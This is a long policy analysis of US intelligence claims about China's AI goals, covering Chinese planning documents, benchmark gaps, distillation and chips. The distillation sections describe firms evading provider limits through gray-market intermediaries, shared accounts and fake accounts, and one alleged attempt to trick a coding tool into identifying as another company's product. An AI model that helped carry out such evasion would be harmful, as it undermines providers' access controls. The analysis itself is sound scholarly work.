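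Retellings tend to overstate the goal. Caixin's headline has China leading the world by 2025, but the article describes only breakthroughs in theory by that year and becoming the major center by 2030. In the plan, the State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that its supply of top AI talent was "far from meeting demand".

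The plan's translators disagreed about how seriously to take it. In DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, they found it full of "vagaries and grandiose ambitions" but also containing real signals. According to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, the team of four published three different views of the plan. One view was that it was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", and another was that it was a bureaucratic maneuver by the officials who drafted it. If officials wrote the 2030 goal partly to win money and attention inside the government, it is weaker evidence of what China's leaders intend. Still, the State Council issued the plan to meet requirements from the Communist Party's Central Committee, so it reflected more than the wishes of a single ministry.

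### The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025

Eight years later, the emphasis had moved to putting AI to use. The State Council (2025), in its *Opinions* on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, usually called "AI Plus", told ministries and provinces to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its targets for the use of "smart terminal devices" and AI agents were more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It also set a goal for China to have "fully entered" a new stage in its economy and society by 2035.

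The State Council's target concerns the use of smart devices and agents, as does the official summary, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025). The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the target too broadly, as integrating AI into 90 percent of China's economy. The State Council's examples of smart devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. Consumers who replace old phones may therefore move the country closer to the target even if their employers use no AI.

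The State Council also does not specify what the 90 percent is a share of. It could be people, households, companies or products sold. The State Council gives no starting figure either, so officials will have much freedom in 2030 to decide whether China has met the target.

AI Plus does call for China to lead, but in particular areas. China should "take the lead" in integrating AI with the six fields by 2027, and it should develop "internationally influential" open-source projects, whose code or models anyone may use. A companion plan for factories, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem but for an industrial scale "among the highest in the world". Chinese officials evidently distinguish between leading and being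 one of the leaders, since the plan uses both standards.

### The five-year plan of March 2026

China's legislature adopted the 15th five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, at the close of a session that ended on 12 March 2026, according to the defense publisher Janes. The government published the plan on 13 March, and the American agencies stopped taking in information for their report on 14 March. The agencies could have read the draft, which had been before the legislature since 5 March, but the plan cannot be the source of a judgment they had made a year earlier.

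One of the main objectives of China's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is to secure "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" of science and technology, according to the English version from EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform. "Co-leading" is hard to reconcile with displacement, because it implies that someone else leads too. On AI, the planners want to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", which concerns the use of AI more than the models themselves. They also call for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies, and for an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software.

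The plan has twenty headline indicators, from life expectancy to grain production, and none of them measures AI. The closest is core digital industries' share of the economy, which the planners want to raise from 10.5 to 12.5 percent. One might expect a government with a target date for overtaking another country in AI to track its progress, although it could do so in private.

The language around these targets is more combative. The planners want China to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition", and they complain of "hegemony and power politics", a standard Chinese criticism of Washington. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) concluded that Beijing was treating "technological dominance" as a core goal of national security, which goes well beyond "leading or co-leading".

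### Overtaking America or spreading AI at home

Several specialists see a real contest in these documents. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments on the new plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan, and points out military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls the plan "sharper, more security-driven" than the last one. Chinese confidence has also grown. The researcher Meicen Sun recalls in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) that five years ago Chinese science policymakers were still thinking about how not to fall too far behind the United States.

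These three scholars claim less than the agencies do. Triolo writes mostly about bottlenecks and control over critical technologies, and a country under American export controls would care about both even if it did not aim to overtake anyone. Chorzempa stresses how much the Chinese plan resembles the US AI Action Plan. The US plan is blunter and sets a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". If warlike language proved that a country intends to displace a rival, it would prove this of the United States at least as much as of China.

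A second group thinks Beijing mainly wants AI to do useful work in the economy. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes several of them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has a "very instrumental" view of AI, with officials asking what the technology can do for their economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that spreading AI widely suits a country with strong industry, abundant data from particular sectors and plenty of mid-level talent.

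This group is especially doubtful that China is racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Graham Webster, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, told Transformer that he does not find the American "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI in most Chinese discussion. The documents are consistent with his view, since AI Plus does not mention AGI and the five-year plan has only a phrase about "exploring pathways towards general AI". The writer Johanna Costigan adds in the DigiChina forum that the government's 2026 work report leaves AGI out, and that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to a humanlike mind. China's top economic planning body has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

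Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so the two should not count as independent support. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger version of the argument, that the race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and that the real race is among mostly American companies.

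The skeptics have the better case on AGI, but the American agencies never wrote that China was racing to build it. They wrote about a "global AI leader", which a country might become by getting its technology used everywhere. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By his definition, a government that spreads cheap models through its own economy and then through developing countries is competing for leadership, whatever its officials think about AGI. Evidence that China cares most about adoption therefore does not refute the agencies' claim, and supports it if "leader" is used in Sacks's sense.

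Two of Transformer's supporting points are also weaker than they look. The first is that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised roughly $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But two equally ambitious rivals could have different amounts of money. The second is that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. Yet the five-year plan calls for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, and for studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains the national network as a way to send work to underused data centers. That is different from using all the best machines for one giant model, but it would give the state more of the control that an AGI project requires.

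It is also difficult to identify a single Chinese aim, because the goals of companies and the government can differ. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to build AGI, while the government treats it as something to explore. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues that the state makes it profitable for companies to follow national priorities rather than ordering them to build particular models. One example is the finance ministry's proposal to give domestic products a 20 percent price advantage when the government compares bids. CNAS noted in 2018 that private companies had been working on AI before the government's recent support began.

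China's public position, as the State Council put it in 2025, is that AI is an "international public good" in which all countries should have an equal part. A government that planned to displace the United States might well say the same, and US intelligence agencies may have intercepted franker statements. The public documents show that China wants to reach the top level in AI by 2030, depend less on foreign technology and use AI throughout its economy and armed forces. The inference that it also wants to displace the United States is fair if *zhuyao* means "primary" but weak if it means "major". These documents alone could support saying that China "probably" has this aim, but hardly the 2025 assessment's "almost certainly" or the 2026 assessment's unqualified statement.

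### Adoption in China

The agencies also claim that China "is driving AI adoption at scale", at home and abroad. The word "driving" is well supported. China has AI Plus and its companion for factories, which includes the selection of 1,000 model companies. The five-year plan also encourages government bodies to buy computing services and promises lower computing costs for small firms. Triolo reports that loans to small and medium technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, though the figure covers every kind of technology. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, calls the five-year plan as a whole "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

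Evidence of actual use is patchier, and some of it suggests the opposite. Schaefer cites figures from a Chinese state-backed think tank that put the country's use of cloud computing at about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. Cloud computing is the easiest way for an ordinary business to use AI without buying its own machines. Schaefer blames the gap on state-owned companies and government agencies, which for years preferred to run their own data centers. As a result, many small data centers compete for the same scarce AI chips and use them inefficiently.

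Low cloud use suggests that the part of the economy closest to the state, where Beijing's orders should have the most influence, has been slow to adopt the systems that make AI cheap to use. It does not prove low AI use, because a company can download a model and run it on its own computers.

Driverless taxis better support the agencies' view. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in the DigiChina forum that they have spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities have allowed commercial service in only six. She credits how quickly China's hierarchical government can change laws, approve projects and run local trials once it decides that an industry is strategic. However, the number of cities does not measure ridership, and an industry that needs special state permission is a poor guide to the rest.

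Charles Sun says that Alibaba Cloud, one of the country's largest providers of computing services, has built clusters of Chinese-made chips that serve more than 400 clients. Those clients are a tiny fraction of China's companies, and the figure measures demand for one firm's domestic hardware, not for AI in general. None of these numbers comes close to showing what share of Chinese companies or workers use AI, which is what "at scale" would have to mean.

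Beijing's list of the strengths behind this adoption only partly matches the agencies' list of talent, data, government money and partnerships. In AI Plus, the State Council counts "abundant data resources" among China's advantages, along with a complete industrial system and many settings in which to apply AI. It treats talent as something to build up, calling for "unconventional approaches" to developing leading researchers. The agencies leave out industry, which is the advantage that Ng and the Chinese planners both stress and the one most likely to matter if the contest is about using AI.

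### Chinese models abroad and in American companies

Much of China's reach abroad comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the models. Chorzempa notes that the Chinese government boasted in its 2026 work report that Chinese models "spearheaded" the growth of the global open-source ecosystem. AI Plus includes help for developing countries that want to build up their own AI, which fits the "burgeoning global partnerships" mentioned in the American report.

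Two Republican-chaired committees of the House of Representatives, the Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report on 20 November 2026, eight months after the threat assessment. It is the most detailed American inquiry into the subject. The committees announced it in the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

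The committees worked for seven months, starting in April 2026. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, a short-term rental company; DoorDash, a food delivery company; and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They reviewed written answers and the companies' internal records of how they had evaluated models. They also received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics.

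The committees first found that Chinese open-weight models are "already widely used across the American economy", though much of this use is hard to track. Second, they found that the models are attractive because they are cheap, companies can adapt them, and they perform nearly as well as the best, while no American open-weight model offers the same value. The committees also found that much of China's progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, that Beijing is deliberately using open-weight models to make other countries dependent, and that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss.

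The second finding is the best supported, because the companies' own records are good evidence of why they chose a model. The first has weaker support, because evidence from three technology companies cannot show how common Chinese models are among American businesses. If much of the use is hard to track, nobody has a reliable total. Altered copies of a model can pass into other products under new names, so any count could easily miss a large part of the use. The leading American developers whom the committees consulted compete with the Chinese models, so they have a commercial interest in how Congress sees those models. Outside readers cannot check the report's classified annex.

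The finding about a deliberate strategy rests partly on Chinese texts. The committees write that the State Council directed the construction of an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". That is close to the wording of AI Plus, but influence is a milder goal than dependence. As evidence that China seeks dependence, they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These researchers do not make policy, and they may have been recommending an approach or interpreting an existing one.

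The committees' better evidence is financial. They report that leading Chinese developers lose large sums on their models and depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing to stay in business. Charles Sun offers a commercial explanation for DeepSeek's releases. He argues that when computing power is scarce, it makes business sense to give the model away and compete on efficiency, and that this "happens to serve state goals". Both accounts can be true, since a company may publish its models for its own reasons and receive state money because officials like the result.

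Dependence on a model also differs from dependence on equipment, because a company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it on its own machines and the developer cannot turn it off. The committees, however, argue that Chinese AI is worse than the Huawei and ZTE telecom gear that Congress eventually spent $5 billion to "rip and replace", because altered copies of a model are harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower and replacing them can take months.

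The greater risk is that future Chinese models will come with tighter terms. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees see this as China imposing tougher terms once customers cannot switch. But restrictions would also slow the spread of Chinese AI abroad, which would hurt Beijing if it were relying on adoption to lead in AI. American companies would keep the versions they already had, but those would fall further behind with each new release.

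## How Chinese models compare and what they owe to American ones

The agencies rank China as "the most capable competitor" in AI but do not measure how far it trails the United States. Public tests from 2026 support the ranking, and most put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best generally available American models. The agencies' explanation of how China got so close is less satisfactory. In March they credited talent, data, government money and partnerships. In September the NSA and the FBI, two of the organizations behind that report, wrote that copying from American models was the core of Chinese companies' strategy.

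### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4

The most detailed public comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. It was also the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

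The testers used nine sets of problems in five fields. They compared DeepSeek V4 with three American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Each figure is the percentage of tasks a model solved.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
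| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (advanced science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles; not public) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

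DeepSeek's own results were more favorable to V4 than CAISI's. On the tests the company chose, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both results are possible because V4's relative performance varied by test. As the table shows, it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but was far behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

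CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, so its methods matter. It committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't select them after seeing the results to favor American models. It also ran V4 with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced the developer's published GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty setup.

DeepSeek's V4 trails GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public software test and by 34 on the hidden one. The wider gap does not establish that DeepSeek trained V4 to do well on public tests, because GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, falls in almost exactly the same way, from 73 to 41 percent. The hidden test may be harder, and so better at separating strong models from middling ones. The mathematics tests leave little room for a gap to appear, because every model scores 90 percent or higher.

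CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it is 50 percent when the two are equal. On the scale CAISI published, every extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 should solve it about 7 percent of the time.

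Eight months can therefore make a large difference on hard problems, but it hardly matters on easy ones, where price may decide which model a company buys. CAISI looked for an American model similar to V4 in ability and price, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 had a modest price advantage: it was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, on a report by the browser maker Mozilla, calls Chinese models "drastically cheaper", but it compares them with frontier American models, which are better as well as more expensive.

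### Turning a score into a lag in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Part of that variation comes from the timing of releases. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears and grows again with the next American release. A Chinese model's score also usually falls between those of two American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can count the months since the release of the American model just below, which makes the lag look too long, or the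 one just above, which makes it look too short. scaling01 prefers the third method, fitting a smooth line through each country's scores and comparing the lines.

The choice can change the answer by a factor of two in Epoch AI's own figures. In early 2026 the best open-weight models, a group that Chinese companies largely lead, scored on average eight points below the best closed ones. Epoch put the frontier's rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the lag is 8 ÷ 14 of a year, or about seven months.

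Epoch itself puts the lag for the same eight points at four months, probably because the frontier had sped up. GPT-5.2 scored about 152 in December 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the two scores are on the same scale, the frontier rose 22 points in eleven months, or 24 a year, and at that rate eight points take four months. Epoch also notes that eight points is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. The same gap in ability can therefore equal four, seven or eight months.

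If American models start improving faster and Chinese models stay eight points behind, the lag in months falls even though the gap in scores hasn't changed, because American models take less time to gain eight points. A report that China has cut the lag from seven months to four therefore doesn't by itself show that the gap in scores has narrowed.

On this index, the best open-weight models were about as far from the top in early 2026 as Google, one of America's leading AI companies, was in the autumn. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), eight points below the record that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a few weeks later.

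All these estimates exclude models that companies have not released publicly. CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, and Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview from general release in 2026 because of its hacking ability. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the gap between the two countries' laboratories is wider than the gap between their products. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, so outsiders cannot determine how far off the estimates are.

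### Kimi K3 and the claim that the gap had closed

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, made the strongest Chinese claim of 2026 when it said that its Kimi K3 model performed about as well as the best American models, such as Claude Fable. It released the model on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that some analysts thought it could narrow the gap with American models to "weeks". Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country, but he contrasted Moonshot's claim with a government test on which the model had done poorly.

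CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 only on hacking and published the results on 23 July as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part of the test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall. The leading American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

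Kimi K3's poor hacking score rules out general parity with American models, though it does not show that the model was behind in everything. Moonshot may have focused on other abilities. But hacking is among the abilities that matter most to a national security agency.

By the autumn another Chinese company, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), had done better. Its GLM-5.3 led all open-weight models on Epoch's hacking index and matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model was comparable at building attacks to Mythos Preview, which was then five months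 old. Five months is barely shorter than six, but the committees have a stronger case against the word "safely", because a short lag leaves defenders little time to prepare before anyone can download the same ability.

The agencies' ranking holds up reasonably well against this evidence. The American lead they assume appears on every independent measure. There is less direct evidence that China comes second, because CAISI and Epoch compare China only with the United States. But if McGuire is right that the world's best open-weight model is Chinese, any rival for second place would need a better closed model, and none of these comparisons identifies one.

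### How distillation works

The agencies' list of Chinese strengths omits distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the other one the student. In general terms, the process goes as follows:

1. The developer picks a skill, such as writing code, and collects thousands of tasks that call for it.
2. It gives the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the developer saves that too, because a worked solution teaches more than a bare result.
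3. It checks the answers, often with another model as the grader, and throws out the bad ones.
4. It trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's parameters until answers like the teacher's become more probable.
5. It tests the student and goes back to the teacher for more examples where the student is weak.

A company that owns both models can do this more thoroughly. At each word, the teacher assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the student can learn from all those probabilities. An outsider who pays for access usually gets only the finished text, which contains much less information.

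Chinese researchers have openly described using the method. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. In one paper from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a second OpenAI model. The team used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

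Much of distillation's appeal is economic. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer could pay for an expensive query once and train on the answer repeatedly. That suits companies short of computing power, but they still need advanced chips, and distillation cannot transfer everything the teacher model can do. The Shanghai team warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

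An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had also trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

### The September advisory

In April 2026 the White House accused China of running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk. The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the fullest official account on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had taken billions of tokens (the pieces of words that models read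 and write) from American models in millions of exchanges.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which made the models, sell access to ordinary customers but forbid some uses and do not serve every country. According to the three agencies, the Chinese companies got around these limits by using a gray market of intermediaries, sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and running software that switched to another route when one was blocked. The agencies advise American companies to watch for unusual patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

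The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it then compared with Claude Fable. They say MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data the company obtained by distillation.

Their main conclusion is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak because the number of tokens a company collects shows how much it wanted them, not how much they improved its model. Billions of tokens is also a small amount compared with the trillions that developers use in the first stage of training a large model, though a small set of well-chosen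 examples late in training can improve a model a great deal. The Shanghai team evidently hoped for this when it trained a large model on 10,750 examples.

The details contain errors or at least loose wording. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models, and the list includes GPT-5. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. The agencies may have had later updates to the DeepSeek models in mind, but they do not mention any. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download and use, so Moonshot did not need to obtain it covertly. These problems suggest that the agencies did not check the lists very carefully, but they do not show that the campaigns did not happen.

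*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, cites supporting evidence from Anthropic, which reported that at least three Chinese developers ran campaigns totaling more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages nearly 700 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could produce, so the pattern across accounts is stronger evidence than the activity of any single one. Anthropic is best placed to know because it can see its own records, but it also competes with the companies it accuses. The institute adds that DeepSeek's model often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because by late 2024 the web was full of text that ChatGPT had written, and a model could have picked up the habit there.

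The agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which means a 55 to 80 percent chance if they were following the usual scale. Even if the government was aware of the campaigns, it may not have directed them. Reuters found that, in official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation, partly to make AI cheap enough for factories, but does not tell companies to distill American models.

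This makes it harder to explain why the March report leaves the subject out. The campaigns had been going on for more than a year by then, and the White House made its accusation only weeks later. The agencies may not have agreed on the evidence in time, or may have omitted the subject to improve relations with Beijing. No ordinary reader would take "extensive datasets" on their list of Chinese strengths to include data from American models, though one could argue that it does.

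### The House finding and espionage against AI laboratories

Congress reached much the same view as the September advisory. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China announced a report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, on the legal and illegal ways China acquires chips and AI (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). The joint House report of November attributed "much of the PRC's apparent progress" to extraction from American models, and added that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones. If the firms do so knowingly, their contribution is trade rather than theft.

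The November finding should not count as separate confirmation of the September advisory, because it names that advisory among its sources. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also reported that the finding drew partly on agency advisories. The information from American companies concerns why they use Chinese models, not how Chinese developers trained those models.

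Spying on a laboratory could in principle narrow the gap much faster than distillation. A distiller gets a model's answers and has to build another model that can learn from them. Stealing the weights would give a spy the model itself, and a spy who stole training methods could use them to build others.

Two hearings in the summer of 2026 dealt with Chinese economic espionage. On 25 June, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China that Beijing runs a "highly accelerated and multifaceted effort" to steal commercial and technological secrets. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that he said the campaign combined hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment, and had been instrumental in China's economic and military rise.

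In July the House Intelligence Committee asked whether the intelligence agencies had adapted since the September 2001 attacks. Former officials told the committee that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). Seth Jones, a national security expert, described extensive collection by Chinese intelligence inside the United States. Benjamin Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government was less able to understand or shape the technology because private companies were driving it (IANS, *China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat landscape, US security experts warn*, 2026). His point applies to espionage too, since private companies hold the most valuable secrets.

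This testimony makes a good case that American laboratories are targets, but it offers much less evidence about what China has obtained from them. Shedd's broad claim covers decades of theft across the whole economy. The testimony doesn't show how much of China's progress in AI, if any, came from stolen secrets.

Some witnesses and lawmakers at the June hearing worried more about the American response to Beijing's campaigns. They agreed that the United States must check the campaigns, but argued that broad measures against students, property owners and researchers of Chinese descent, and against private Chinese companies, would undermine American security. John Yang, who heads the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Fairness is one reason to listen to him. Another is that the intelligence agencies list talent first among China's strengths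 in AI, and a policy that drove researchers of Chinese descent out of American laboratories would add to that talent.

### Replies to the accusation

Reuters noted that distillation is common around the world and is not illegal in itself. The three American agencies also call it a legitimate and useful technique, but object to the scale and the methods. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors, but breaking those terms is not the same as theft.

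American and Chinese officials argued in Chengdu in July 2026 over when distillation becomes theft. US Commerce Department representatives warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete promises. The same month, China's commerce ministry said that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises" had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

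That may well be true, and it would support the claim that the practice is normal. But it does not answer the charge about fake accounts and hidden routes, because a company that wants to learn from an open-weight Chinese model can usually just download it.

The most important disagreement for the 2026 assessment is over why Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement. The second account fits better with what is known about distillation, since a student model also needs a good base model, a great deal of computing power and engineers who can put the two together. Distillation could still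 be the largest factor.

### How to find out what distillation contributes

The lag doesn't show whether a Chinese company learned mainly from the outputs of American models. A company that did would always be some months behind, because it would have to wait for each new American model, but a company that worked independently with fewer chips would be behind too. DeepSeek V4's uneven scores, strong in mathematics and weak on hidden tests, don't answer the question either. GPT-5.4 mini has the same profile, and OpenAI may have distilled it from a larger model of its own.

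A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could take one base model, train one copy with examples from an American teacher model and another without them, and compare the two on tests that neither developer has seen. They could then convert the difference into months using the frontier's rate of progress, just as Epoch's eight points convert to four or seven months. The Chinese companies have presumably run such comparisons internally. Outsiders could run smaller ones on open-weight base models, though the result would depend on the quality of the second copy's training data.

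American companies could also plant unusual but harmless details in the replies they send to suspected distillers. If a later Chinese model repeated those details, that would be strong evidence that its developer had trained on the replies, but it would not show that the training improved the model.

The most practical test of whether distillation was the core of Chinese development is already under way, as American companies try to cut off the distillers. If they succeed and distillation was the core, the gap in scores should widen over the next few model releases. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility in late November of a lag of up to nine months. But he also cites export controls as well as the crackdown on distillation, and Washington tightened its chip rules that month, so if Chinese models fall further behind in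 2027, it will be hard to tell which was responsible. If Chinese models keep up even though the crackdown has worked, the three agencies will have been wrong to call distillation the core.

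## Advanced chips and American policy

A Chinese developer that trains on an American model's answers still needs chips to train its own model, and more chips to serve it to customers. The intelligence agencies therefore had good reason to treat advanced chips as the basis of AI leadership. But they did not say how far China trails in making these chips, or that American export controls help keep it behind. Those controls changed several times in 2025 and 2026, and by December Congress was investigating how Nvidia's chips had reached China despite them.

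### What the chips do and where they come from

An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the logic that feed it data. Training a large model spreads the arithmetic over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number for GPT-4 at about 25,000 chips and cites estimates that training could take millions by 2030.

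Running a model places different demands on a chip than training does. The chip first processes the whole prompt, which takes mostly arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's parameters from memory for each one, so memory speed matters more. The agencies mention only training, but a chip shortage also limits how many people can use AI, which is relevant to their claim that China is driving adoption "at scale".

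Very few companies can supply the most advanced parts. Nvidia, in California, is the leading designer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips, the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix produce much of the memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits.

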